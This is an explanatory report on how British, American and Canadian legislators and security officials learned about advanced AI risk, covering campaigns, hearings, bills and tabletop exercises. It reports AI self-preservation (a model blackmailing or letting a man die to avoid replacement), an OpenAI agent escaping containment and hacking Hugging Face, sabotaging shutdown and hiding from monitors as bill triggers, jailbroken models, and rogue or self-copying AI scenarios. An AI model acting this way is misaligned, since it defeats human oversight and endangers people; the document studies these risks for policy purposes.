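The statement's first paragraph reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. The second contrasts specialised AI, which boosts growth and science, with superintelligent AI, which "would compromise national and global security". The third and last asks Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

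Signing the text takes some courage. Staffers and MPs who saw an early version told ControlAI that nobody would put their name to anything containing the word "extinction". But the wording is milder than the campaign. Signatories acknowledge the fact that eminent people have warned of extinction, without having to say that they expect it themselves, and they do not ask for a ban. For Labour MPs, the regulation in the third paragraph was already party policy because, as LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) pointed out, the party had promised it in its manifesto.

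Many signatories seem to have signed without a briefing. According to lgonza and a co-author, about 48.5% of the politicians who had not already signed did so after a meeting. Even if that rate applied to all 160 meetings, the meetings would account for only about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so must have signed by email or before their meeting began. Some of them may understand the subject very well, but they had not learned it from a ControlAI briefing when they signed.

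The people who accept a meeting are not typical either. The signatories include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI. Lord Fairfax told the Lords that he had first spoken about the subject in his twenties, after reading a book by an Oxford astrophysicist. The success rate rose from a third to nearly half as existing supporters began introducing their colleagues. Better briefings may have helped, but a friendlier audience would also have raised the rate.

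Legislators' later statements are better evidence of what they understand. In February 2026 one of them asked the science department how it defined AI loss of control and whether other departments shared the definition, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which republishes parliamentary records. The legislator had noticed that officials can use the same words for different dangers. Baroness Berger, another signatory, told Fortune (2026) that "we have no idea when these systems could come into play", which fits the evidence better than many confident forecasts do.

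García Martínez reads the signatures as a sign that legislators understand the issue and care about it. To find out whether they do, an independent pollster would have to question a random sample of MPs, including those who ignored ControlAI's emails, and ask them to explain how a loss of control would happen. ControlAI's figures cannot replace such a poll because they come from records of its own meetings.

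### The comparison with eight other campaigns

The same two Torchbearer members compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to choose the most effective charitable causes. They called ControlAI's campaign among the fastest and most resource-efficient they had found, and recommended giving it more money. They also disclosed a conflict of interest, since the data came from ControlAI, which commented on the draft and whose staff helped found Torchbearer.

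The post contains enough figures to check the claim about speed. ControlAI gathered 125 names in about 16 months, or about 94 a year, but only about 46 of them were MPs. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, a campaign begun in 2005 for a climate law, got 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion in three and a half years, or about 118 a year, and Parliament passed the law. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union, recruited 87 MPs in about a year. If only MPs count, both of these campaigns were much faster than ControlAI's.

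ControlAI does better after adjusting for staff, since it had about three people working on Parliament and the Big Ask had 10 to 20. But Zero Hour, a climate campaign with one or two such people, recruited about 45 parliamentarians a year, a rate per person similar to ControlAI's. In the post's favour, these campaigns are well known and fairly successful, which makes them a hard standard for a new group. ControlAI's subject was also unfamiliar, while most politicians already accepted the climate campaigns' subject when they started.

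The recruitment figures are therefore broadly believable, and anyone can check the names. The authors used their own judgment to rate how much each campaign asked of legislators. They rate ControlAI's request as "high", although the governing party had already promised the regulation. Their advice on funding also depends on whether signatures lead to policy, which they concede is not yet known.

### Two debates, an amendment and a bill

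Some signatories have also raised the issue in Parliament. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax mentioned a warning from the head of MI5 and asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Three weeks later Lord Hunt opened a debate on an international moratorium and thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament). In February Baroness Berger asked when the government expected superintelligence. Lord Leong replied that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, and that AISI was helping the government assess the risk (Parallel Parliament). The MP who opened a debate on AI safety in December 2025 thanked another campaign group, PauseAI, for help in preparing it (Parallel Parliament).

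In March 2026 Alex Sobel tabled amendment NC12 to a government bill on cyber security. ControlAI helped draft it, and 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. According to ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, NC12 would have allowed regulations giving a minister the power to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an "AI security or operational emergency". The term covered events likely to cause large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life. The minister would also have had to report on possible causes, including superintelligence.

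This modest proposal for capacity to act would also have been useful against an ordinary cyberattack. The Commons debated the bill on 16 June and voted on three amendments. Members rejected one, on foreign interference and reliance on foreign technology, by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The bill went to the Lords the next day, apparently without Sobel's clause, since he then appealed to peers to take it up.

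Sobel's next proposal went much further. On 8 September he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill through a ten-minute rule motion, which gives a backbencher a short slot to argue for a new law. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, ControlAI wrote the bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes Sobel telling the Commons, "No company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control."

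The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which ControlAI published in draft before Sobel spoke, defines superintelligence by the harm a system could do rather than by how clever it is. A system qualifies if it can seriously damage British security because it can subvert or bypass the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Lawyers may find this easier to work with than "better than humans at everything". But it also makes Sobel's claim partly true by definition, because a system that the authorities could reliably control would not count as superintelligent. A prosecutor would have to prove that a system had these capabilities, ideally before it used them.

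For that reason the draft also covers earlier steps. It would be an offence to deliberately make an AI system materially better at autonomously breaking into computer networks, even if the developer meant well. It would also be an offence to work on automating AI research so that systems largely set its direction without human approval at each stage. Individuals could face life imprisonment, and companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Frontier companies already use AI to build their next models, so the draft could affect work already under way. The draft also contains errors, including a penalty clause that refers to the wrong subsection.

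The government declined to support the bill but said it was "exploring" narrower measures on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to change his mind, and the government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Backbench bills very rarely become law without government support, because ministers control most of Parliament's time. Sobel's bill had apparently gone no further by early December 2026.

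The letter is stronger evidence of support than the campaign statement because its signatories endorsed a ban. But they may have done so without reading the draft's provisions on AI research.

### Does common knowledge have to come first?

ControlAI's strategy depends on the idea that a problem must become common knowledge before politicians can deal with it. Each legislator must know about the risk and also know that the others know, so that speaking about it no longer looks eccentric. García Martínez says the first ten signatures were the hardest, and that after 40 or 50 the supporters began recruiting one another.

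This is a believable account of how a subject becomes respectable. It also means that later signatures are weaker evidence of understanding, since a legislator may sign mainly because trusted colleagues already have.

The theory explains government inaction less well. In November 2025 a minister said that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By then Labour had been promising binding regulation for more than a year, and LabourList blamed competing priorities for the delay. Ministers were aware of the risk, but when the bill arrived they disagreed with it. Briefing more backbenchers may put pressure on ministers, but it cannot by itself settle a disagreement about policy.

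One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to complain, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do". García Martínez now suggests practical steps earlier in the conversation, and ControlAI has since helped to write an amendment and a bill. This gives legislators something to do, but it also makes them more dependent on the group. An MP who has four staff and cannot keep up with AI research cannot easily check a long AI bill either, much as the security officials in the American survey could not check what vendors told them.

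Outside events have also made legislators more interested in AI. García Martínez credits sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development, and she wrote before the breaches of July 2026. On 30 November Burnham told MPs that it was "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown in importance since he took office in July, The Straits Times reported. He proposed four international guardrails, none of which is a ban on superintelligence: humans should be able to see when AI goes wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should check their work, and AI should serve the public good. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* attributes his concern to conversations with AISI and the heads of AI companies. ControlAI had also briefed the Prime Minister's office, but before Burnham arrived there.

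## How the United States Congress has learned about advanced AI

Members of Congress have had much better access to AI specialists than most British MPs. Since 2023, intelligence chiefs, company founders and senior scientists have briefed them, and Anthropic has given some of them a live demonstration of a frontier model finding software flaws. Yet Congress still had no agreed federal framework for AI in July 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Some of the sessions left a public record, so anyone can check how members used the information.

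### The Senate's briefings and forums of 2023

In the summer of 2023 the Senate held its first three AI briefings for all senators. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, announced them in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Announcing Historic and Vital All Senators Briefings*. He planned one on the state of AI, one on its future, and then a classified one on how adversaries and American agencies would use it.

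The classified session came second, on 11 July, in a secure room at the Capitol. Reuters' *US senators to get classified White House AI briefing Tuesday* listed the director of national intelligence, the deputy defense secretary and the White House science adviser among the briefers. In a letter to colleagues, Schumer (2023) described the subject as American military investment in AI and what rival countries were doing.

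Senators' comments afterwards reflected that agenda. Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, called the matter "very existential", but he meant military competition with China, according to Fox News (2023). Mike Rounds, one of the organisers, said the session had made colleagues realise how much American defence already relied on AI. Tim Kaine, a Democrat, had learned more about American and Chinese capacities but "didn't walk out more concerned". SiliconANGLE's *US senators sound slightly overwhelmed at first-ever classified briefing on artificial intelligence* (2023) reported that Marco Rubio admitted he did not understand enough about AI, and that Martin Heinrich worried that politicians in general did not know how it worked.

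Federal researchers gave the last briefing, which covered where AI was heading, as Schumer announced in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Announcing The Third All-Senate Briefing*. Afterward, Senator Richard Blumenthal spoke about AI's benefits and the need to invest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators hear from government officials at Schumer's third briefing on AI* (2023).

That autumn Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Todd Young ran nine "AI Insight Forums" with more than 150 experts. The *AI Roadmap* from their Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group describes the forums as a chance for frank discussion between people who are "too often siloed from one another". But the eighth forum, on long-term risks, and the ninth, on national security, took place on the same day, 6 December 2023, and had no participants in common. The eighth included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two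 computer scientists who warn about loss of control, along with more optimistic participants. The 21 participants in the ninth included Jack Shanahan, who later co-wrote the foreword to the survey of security practitioners. The senators' summary of the ninth forum covers drones, cyber operations, investment and China, but not loss of control.

In May 2024 the four senators published their conclusions, which called for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI innovation. They noted that nobody agreed on a definition of AGI and asked the Senate's committees to define it, estimate its likelihood and dangers, and then devise a policy. They put this request in the chapter on national security instead of the one on AI risks. They also asked committees to work out when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it.

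No committee had to act on any of this. In July 2023 Schumer expected to produce legislation within months, but three years later there was still no consensus.

### The hearing of 25 June 2025

The House Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI in June 2025. The hearing's transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead* (2025), gives the fullest view of what legislators thought of superintelligence.

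Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now represents the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told members of Congress that America was in two races. He called the race with China for commercial, military and political advantage an ancient game with new pieces. He described the race towards superintelligence as "humanity against time", because people might lose control of such systems whoever built them. He urged Congress to set up a classified programme to measure the risk of loss of control. If uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, he said, Washington should consider a narrow dialogue with Beijing.

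In his written statement to the House Select Committee on the CCP, he went further, writing that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and that the United States might need a treaty. He left out the quoted line when he spoke. He may just have been short of time, but that line contradicted the committee's subtitle more directly than any other.

Of the fourteen members who questioned the witnesses, only four asked about AI that might act against its operators or escape them. The table sorts seven members' questions by the understanding they showed.

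| Member | Question | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Raja Krishnamoorthi (Democrat) | In an Anthropic experiment, did an AI let a man die to avoid being replaced? | Awareness |
| Dusty Johnson (Republican) | Could too much attention to safety slow America down? | Awareness |
| Ritchie Torres (Democrat) | Is the Manhattan Project the right model for a race to superintelligence? | Awareness |
| Neal Dunn (Republican) | Should he worry that a model tried blackmail, and could Chinese AI behave well for months and then change? | Awareness, with some comprehension |
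| Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | How can America use AI that does AI research while denying it to China, and where is the red line? | Comprehension |
| Jill Tokuda (Democrat) | Could any state, including the United States, lose control and create an independent AI actor? | Comprehension |
| Ro Khanna (Democrat) | Should outside checks be compulsory for high-risk AI? | Capacity to act |

The sorting is rough, since each member had five minutes and may have understood more than they had time to show. Krishnamoorthi, for instance, illustrated AGI with a clip from *The Matrix*, a film about a war against machines, and described the experiment without saying how contrived it was. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had to add that the company had put the model in extreme circumstances. But Krishnamoorthi also said that nobody should release an AI system, American or Chinese, before knowing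 it was safe, and he announced a bill on AGI safety.

Moran gave the clearest explanation of the technology. He said that programmers no longer write each rule, that AI systems would soon do their own research and development, and that people might not be able to control the results. British parliamentarians had been surprised to learn the first point in their briefings.

Rivalry with China led some members to treat a warning about losing control of AI as a reason to hurry. Beall had warned of a crisis if any nation, particularly a hostile one, developed superintelligence. Johnson restated this as a warning about what would happen if America lost the race, and concluded, "We have got to win." He also suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many members. Torres went further and argued that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the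 century, which assumes that the country would control it.

Moran asked what red line China must not cross. Beall answered that danger starts when an AGI-level system can build its own successors, a line that an American company could cross just as easily. Moran agreed, then returned to the subject of winning the race. Dunn asked whether he should worry about the blackmail experiment. Clark said no, because American companies publish such research, and said that severe risks could come from Chinese models, where the same behaviour might go unreported. Dunn wasn't sure he felt "a lot better". Publishing the research does not fix the behaviour, and Clark's company competes with Chinese developers, though he may have been right that Americans would learn less about Chinese models.

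Tokuda also started from the rivalry, asking whether China or Russia might lose control of their own AI systems, and then extended the question to every country. She had already used most of her time on budget cuts and energy, so she requested written answers, and no witness addressed the question at the hearing.

### What members saw in spring 2026

Ten months later, soon after Anthropic had announced Mythos, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable. Loss of control was only one of many worries members raised. They also asked about deepfake pornography, energy use, civil servants who put sensitive data into chatbots, and military AI that might refuse to kill. Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026). Robert Atkinson,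 who founded a technology think tank, replied that he did not think AI would kill us but wanted the government to fund safety research seriously.

At one briefing that spring, members of the House Homeland Security Committee saw "jailbroken" models, whose users had bypassed the built-in safeguards, and learned how such tools could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called it "very scary" and wanted guardrails. His colleague Andy Ogles said that Congress was "light years behind". The same week, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the committee's staff separate classified briefings on their new cyber models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*.

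In mid-May Anthropic executives demonstrated Mythos to the committee. An aide who attended concluded that federal agencies urgently needed the most advanced models to find and fix weaknesses before an enemy exploited them, according to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026). People who see a dangerous ability may therefore want the government to use it more, as well as want safeguards.

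Letters to the administration followed that week. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and 34 other House members from both parties asked the national cyber director for a joint response by government and industry and for wider defensive access to such models, according to MLex's *US House lawmakers urge 'federal-industry' response to AI-charged cyber threats* (2026). The footnotes to the Office of Rep. Bob Latta's *AI Discovered Vulnerability Coordination Letter* (2026) include Reuters reports and an OpenAI web page. A public letter can't cite a secret briefing, so the legislators had to make their case from public sources. Senator Jim Banks, also a Republican, wrote to five senior officials and praised their handling of the new threats, according to his office's *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (2026).

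### The July breach and the AI Kill Switch Act

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped containment during a security test and set off a hack of Hugging Face, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Two days later Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

The published draft of the bill is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the breach probably did not prompt it. One of Lieu's reasons for the bill was that the Commerce Department had "awkwardly" used an export law in June to hold back Anthropic's newest models, BBC's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) reported. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) later objected that the two sides had settled that dispute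 "outside of public view".

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if they bring in at least $500 million a year and outsiders can use them. Their operators would have to be able to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down. Operators would also have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it.

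The homeland security secretary could order a company to take any of these steps after determining that such an incident had occurred. The secretary would first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate. Four kinds of incident would count:

- an AI system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
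- it does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- a "loss-of-control scenario" occurs.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. It could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The secretary would have to send Congress a report on each order.

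This would give a named official the authority and the procedure that respondents in the practitioner survey found missing. However, the text defines a "loss-of-control scenario" broadly, as any case in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The program that circled a racecourse collecting points would qualify if it were big enough. This breadth would let the government step in early, but an official could also use it to interfere over a minor fault.

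In other respects the bill is narrow. It excludes whatever happens during "structured testing", and OpenAI's agent escaped during a test. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agent got out, so it is uncertain whether the bill would cover the escape. The bill may also miss models that a company uses only for its own research, the models that matter most for recursive self-improvement. The secretary could close that gap by rule, because the bill allows the definitions to be updated yearly. The secretary would act through the director of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, which reportedly lacked full access to Mythos in May.

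On 6 August Lieu called on Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year because AI agents were still breaking into other companies (CNBC's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)). Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) also called for a congressional investigation.

Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private, hour-long briefing for senators from both parties on September 16. He invited the physicist Max Tegmark, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent modern AI, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026). Semafor reported that Sanders was also preparing a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, while support was growing behind the scenes for a milder bipartisan bill. Khanna, who had asked in 2025 about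 compulsory checks, now wanted the government to certify new models. By early December 2026 the three bills that Hashim and colleagues called the strongest yet had not become law, and apparently neither had Lieu's.

### What moved members most

The demonstrations of 2026 produced the strongest recorded reactions. Pfluger was struck by how much he saw after "just a short amount of time typing in questions". The classified briefing of 2023 drew no recorded reaction as strong, even though the country's intelligence chief gave it. Demonstrations teach mostly about misuse, however, because a presenter can ask a model for help with a bomb in a minute or two but cannot safely stage a real loss of control for a committee.

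The breach at Hugging Face demonstrated the risk to members of Congress in a way that a presenter could not, and it drew attention to existing proposals. These included the Kill Switch Act and a proposal by Senator Mark Warner, made before OpenAI's disclosure, that the National Security Agency (NSA) test the most powerful models before release. Warner later cited the breach as proof that he was right.

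Arguments took effect more slowly than demonstrations, but they seem to have shaped what legislators wrote. Moran listened to Beall and Clark in June 2025 and sponsored the Kill Switch Act 13 months later. Two of the act's triggers, resisting shutdown and hiding from monitors, resemble behaviour that researchers had found in laboratory tests. A hacking demonstration would not have suggested either trigger. Moran is only one member, so this is weak evidence. Reporters also mostly quote members who react strongly, so the public record probably makes demonstrations look more persuasive than they were.

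### Which committee, and behind which door

AI does not "neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee", as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group put it. Congressional committees held four AI hearings in a single week of September 2025, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025). What members learn about AI therefore depends largely on which committees they sit on. The House Homeland Security Committee saw Mythos because it deals with cyber defence. The head of the NSA briefed Warner and Tom Cotton, who lead the Senate Intelligence Committee. Members who sit on agriculture or transport committees might not see Mythos or receive such a briefing, though an AI bill would need votes from members like them too.

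Each committee also hears about AI in terms of its own work. The committee on China heard about loss of control as part of a contest with China, and homeland security members discussed water systems and hackers. Members then proposed giving similar tasks to different agencies. Lieu and Moran chose the Department of Homeland Security, and Warner, from the Intelligence Committee, chose the NSA. Six House members wanted the Commerce Department to accredit independent auditors. The 2023 Senate working group tried to get around these divisions, but it ended by handing its ideas back to the committees.

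Most of the important briefings were closed to the public. In private, officials can discuss secret capabilities, a company can show real vulnerabilities without helping criminals, and members can ask basic questions without embarrassment. But outsiders have to rely on what participants choose to tell them. Schumer called the classified briefing of 2023 a "candid, wake up call", while Kaine was no more worried than before. Even the attendance is uncertain, since Rounds counted 59 senators and Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A 'Candid, Wake Up Call,' Schumer Says* reported about 70. Outsiders cannot establish whether the briefers mentioned loss of control.

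The 2025 hearing was less candid, and Beall softened his message for it, but its transcript shows how Johnson altered the warning and that Tokuda got no answer. Sanders's session with Hinton was a private briefing, though Common Dreams called it a hearing. It left no such transcript, so voters cannot check which of the scientists' arguments, if any, persuaded senators.

### The complaint that Congress is being frightened

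Some witnesses think Congress hears too much about danger. Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst who testified beside Beall and Clark, complained that too much of the conversation was about "all the bad things that could happen". He feared that Americans would become preoccupied with worry while China moved ahead, and suspected, without offering evidence, that nobody in China was having a similar discussion. At the Senate's eighth forum, several participants wanted more attention to the harms AI already causes, partly because working on them would also prepare the government for later harms.

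The critics are right about some of the teaching. A film clip cannot explain how a system would escape control, and getting a jailbroken model to describe an attack does not show that the model offers more than a determined person could find elsewhere. Ogles said most of what he saw was easy to obtain. Members who learn about AI this way may come to fear it without being able to judge a bill about it.

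But Mahnken's main fear has not come true. Johnson was alarmed in 2025 and concluded that America should worry about going too slowly. In May 2026 Latta and his 34 colleagues responded to models like Mythos by asking for wider defensive access to them. Clark told the committee in 2025 that nobody had seen behaviour like the blackmail outside extreme experiments. A year later an agent broke into a real company's systems. This misbehaviour was of a different kind, but no committee or company had staged it to frighten people.

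## A scenario workshop for Canadian security officials

On 26 March 2025, about 30 people spent a day in Ottawa discussing what governments should do about AI systems that did not yet exist. They were security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), an Ontario think tank, hosted the workshop with the Privy Council Office, the department that serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet. The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

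Intelligence analysts at the Privy Council Office had already warned in May 2023 that AI could make unexpected leaps in capability, "leading to moments of strategic surprise". They marked their report, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Inventory* (2023), for official use only, and it became public as an exhibit in an inquiry into foreign interference. Nearly two years after that warning, several people at the workshop said it was the first time such a mix of specialists had met to discuss these questions.

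### Five futures for 2030

Cass-Beggs and da Mota built the scenarios in *AI National Security Scenarios* for CIGI from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, whether people can reliably control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. Five rates of progress, two levels of control and three numbers of developers gave 30 combinations. They picked five, most of them extreme, because they thought governments had neglected them.

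| Scenario | What it assumes about 2030 | What the participants feared |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | AI has barely improved, but it is more reliable and in use everywhere | Lone attackers with better tools; dependence on the same few systems |
| Precarious Precipice | AI does days of expert work alone but falls short of AGI | Loss of human expertise; job losses; AI agents that collude |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more superintelligences, each under human control | Weak oversight of companies; an arms race between states |
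| Hyperpower | One superintelligence, under human control | Nuclear war to stop its owner; tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | One or more superintelligences that nobody controls | Human extinction or enslavement |

Cass-Beggs and da Mota skipped AGI because they expected it to become superintelligence almost at once, as its owners ran many copies at high speed. The American practitioners surveyed in 2026 typically expected five years between the two. If the practitioners are right, the workshop skipped a period in which a government would make many of its most important decisions.

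The organisers also didn't include a separate scenario in which weaker AI escapes control, because they thought weaker systems would be easier to control. The Hugging Face breach happened sixteen months later.

### What the participants concluded

Participants received a background paper in advance. They discussed the scenarios one at a time, listing the risks of each and recommending policies. The day was closer to a seminar than to a war game, because nobody had to issue an order or meet a deadline.

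Those who discussed a rogue superintelligence expected events to move "much faster than decision makers could make decisions". They considered destroying electronics worldwide with electromagnetic pulses, but recognised that this would cause mass starvation. They also proposed kill switches, networks isolated from the internet, stockpiles and citizen defence brigades, partly inspired by Cold War plans for life after a nuclear war. Above all, they wanted an international agreement to stop anyone from creating such a system.

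The scenario led them towards that answer. Cass-Beggs and da Mota had written that once a rogue superintelligence could outthink humanity, it would most likely be too late to stop it. An official who accepts this premise has little to practise except prevention. The group would have had more to decide if the scenario had involved a system that engineers could still stop.

Participants discussed misuse most when considering the weaker AI systems. They concluded that wide adoption of AI would transform national security even if the technology stopped advancing, because criminals and terrorists could do things that once took expertise. They worried that security services would be too set in their ways to notice the change. In the second scenario, they also raised the risk of biological and chemical weapons, and thought that colluding AI agents might lead to a loss of control.

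On readiness, participants mostly described what was missing. They asked for early warning and agreed measures of AI capability, with a response prepared for each threshold. They also wanted protection for whistleblowers and an "AI mission office" to bring people together. One proposed a "Canada Food Guide for AI" to educate the public. These requests suggest that they did not think Canada was ready, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota published no assessment of what the country's agencies could already do.

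The participants' view of the United States looks less sound now than it did then. Some called a Chinese monopoly on superintelligence "the worst thing that could possibly happen", but thought an American one less dangerous because the United States was an ally. When somebody asked what would happen if the alliance shifted, some said Canada should hope to be on America's good side. Fifteen months later, Prime Minister Mark Carney warned that Canada depended too much on foreign AI suppliers and lacked the leverage to push back, according to AP's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns foreign AI platforms can be used* (2026).

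The report's conclusions may also not represent the views of Canada's security officials. Its main finding is that governments must prepare for the possible arrival of AGI or superintelligence within five years, but three of the five scenarios required participants to assume superintelligence by 2030. The report also recommends that nobody develop AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list this among the ideas participants raised but don't say how many agreed.

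### How an exercise is meant to teach

A tabletop exercise puts people under more pressure than a seminar does. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes one that RAND ran four times in 2025. It lasts two hours and needs no preparation.

The exercise begins with a plausible chain of events set 12 to 18 months in the future. A cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, and water and power systems, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. The rest of the world is roughly as it is today, so players cannot rely on defences that don't yet exist.

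Each player then takes a role on the committee of senior officials who advise the American president on national security. An official who normally thinks about AI in general has to work out what one department could do that afternoon. The players question a briefer, argue over the options and advise the president before they know who attacked.

A week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through networks worldwide, and they have to give new advice. Finally, the facilitator asks them to look back at their first decisions. In some RAND exercises, players also consider what the government could have done before the crisis. Notetakers record every power, plan or piece of information that somebody wanted but did not have.

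Players in the RAND runs learned most from not knowing who was responsible. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for a conflict around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help to lock down networks quickly. The government could not confront China and seek its close cooperation at the same time. The players also realised they would need the owners of the affected networks to tell them what the AI was doing.

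Smith and colleagues invited current and former officials, but by their own count only 17 of the 50 players had ever worked in government. The other 33 were analysts, and only one of the four runs consisted entirely of current or former officials. Some of the "participants' views" in their report are therefore those of professional AI policy analysts.

### An invented incident in Ottawa

The following example is invented, since Cass-Beggs and da Mota do not trace an incident through the Canadian government. It follows the style of their workshop but uses RAND's deadlines.

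In the scenario, engineers at a cloud company in Montreal find unknown programs at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, running on machines rented with stolen passwords. Whenever they delete one, another starts elsewhere. The company is the first to notice because the programs are on its network. It calls the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which is part of the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's codebreaking and cyber defence agency. CSE has been interested in AI for some time, and its chief introduced the Canada School of Public Service's *Adopting Artificial Intelligence with Security in Mind* (2024), a video on how to protect Canada's interests as the technology spreads.

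In the scenario, the duty officer first suspects a criminal gang. By morning, analysts at the Communications Security Establishment (CSE) think an AI agent may be copying itself, but only the American company that built the model can confirm this, and CSE can't reach anyone there. Canada's AI Safety Institute might recognise the behaviour, if its staff have the clearance to see CSE's evidence. CSE tells the defence minister, who oversees it, and the prime minister's national security adviser at the Privy Council Office. Somebody must also tell Public Safety Canada, which coordinates the federal response to emergencies, because the affected data centre runs appointment systems for hospitals.

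The players have ten minutes to decide whether to ask the company to shut down the data centre. If the company refuses, they have to find out whether any minister can order the shutdown. In the second turn, copies appear in Ohio and Frankfurt, and the players must choose which government to warn first. In the review, each player names the first call they made and the fact they most needed. They may discover that three departments each thought another had contacted the American developer.

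### Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France

RAND's European branch ran similar exercises with Britain's AISI and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 15 to 20 senior officials in each of three countries played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had funded the company that made it, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset.

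The officials spent part of their time debating whether they faced a crisis, because nobody had agreed in advance what would count as one. They also could not test the model themselves and had to rely on the developer's account of its risks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards and published its weights. Anyone could now run that model, so pressuring the first company no longer solved the problem.

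These findings closely match what the American practitioners wrote in their survey about missing thresholds and dependence on vendors. A government could have learned of both problems at much lower cost by asking its specialists. But reading a report may not show a minister why a missing threshold matters, while losing half an hour of a simulated crisis because of one probably will.

### Whether exercises change what officials think

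None of the published accounts (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, Smith and colleagues, and the summary by Shamir and colleagues) compares participants' views before and after the workshop. Their evidence is what participants said there, shortly after hours of discussion designed to make them take the problem seriously.

Players may also form their conclusions before the exercise begins. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another RAND exercise, in which players who thought AGI would give a decisive advantage to whoever built it first wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The players' advice depended on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

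A better test would be to ask participants the same factual questions before the exercise, just after it and six months later. The questions could include whom they would call about a model that is copying itself, and who can order a data centre to shut down. Unlike opinions about superintelligence, the answers would be right or wrong. The organisers could also put the questions to similar officials who did not take part.

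### Where the method can mislead

The people who design an exercise decide much of what it teaches. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game called Intelligence Rising, played in Paris, in which the team playing the United States blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the team that it had raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. That may be good analysis, but it was the moderator's opinion, and the players could not observe the actual consequences.

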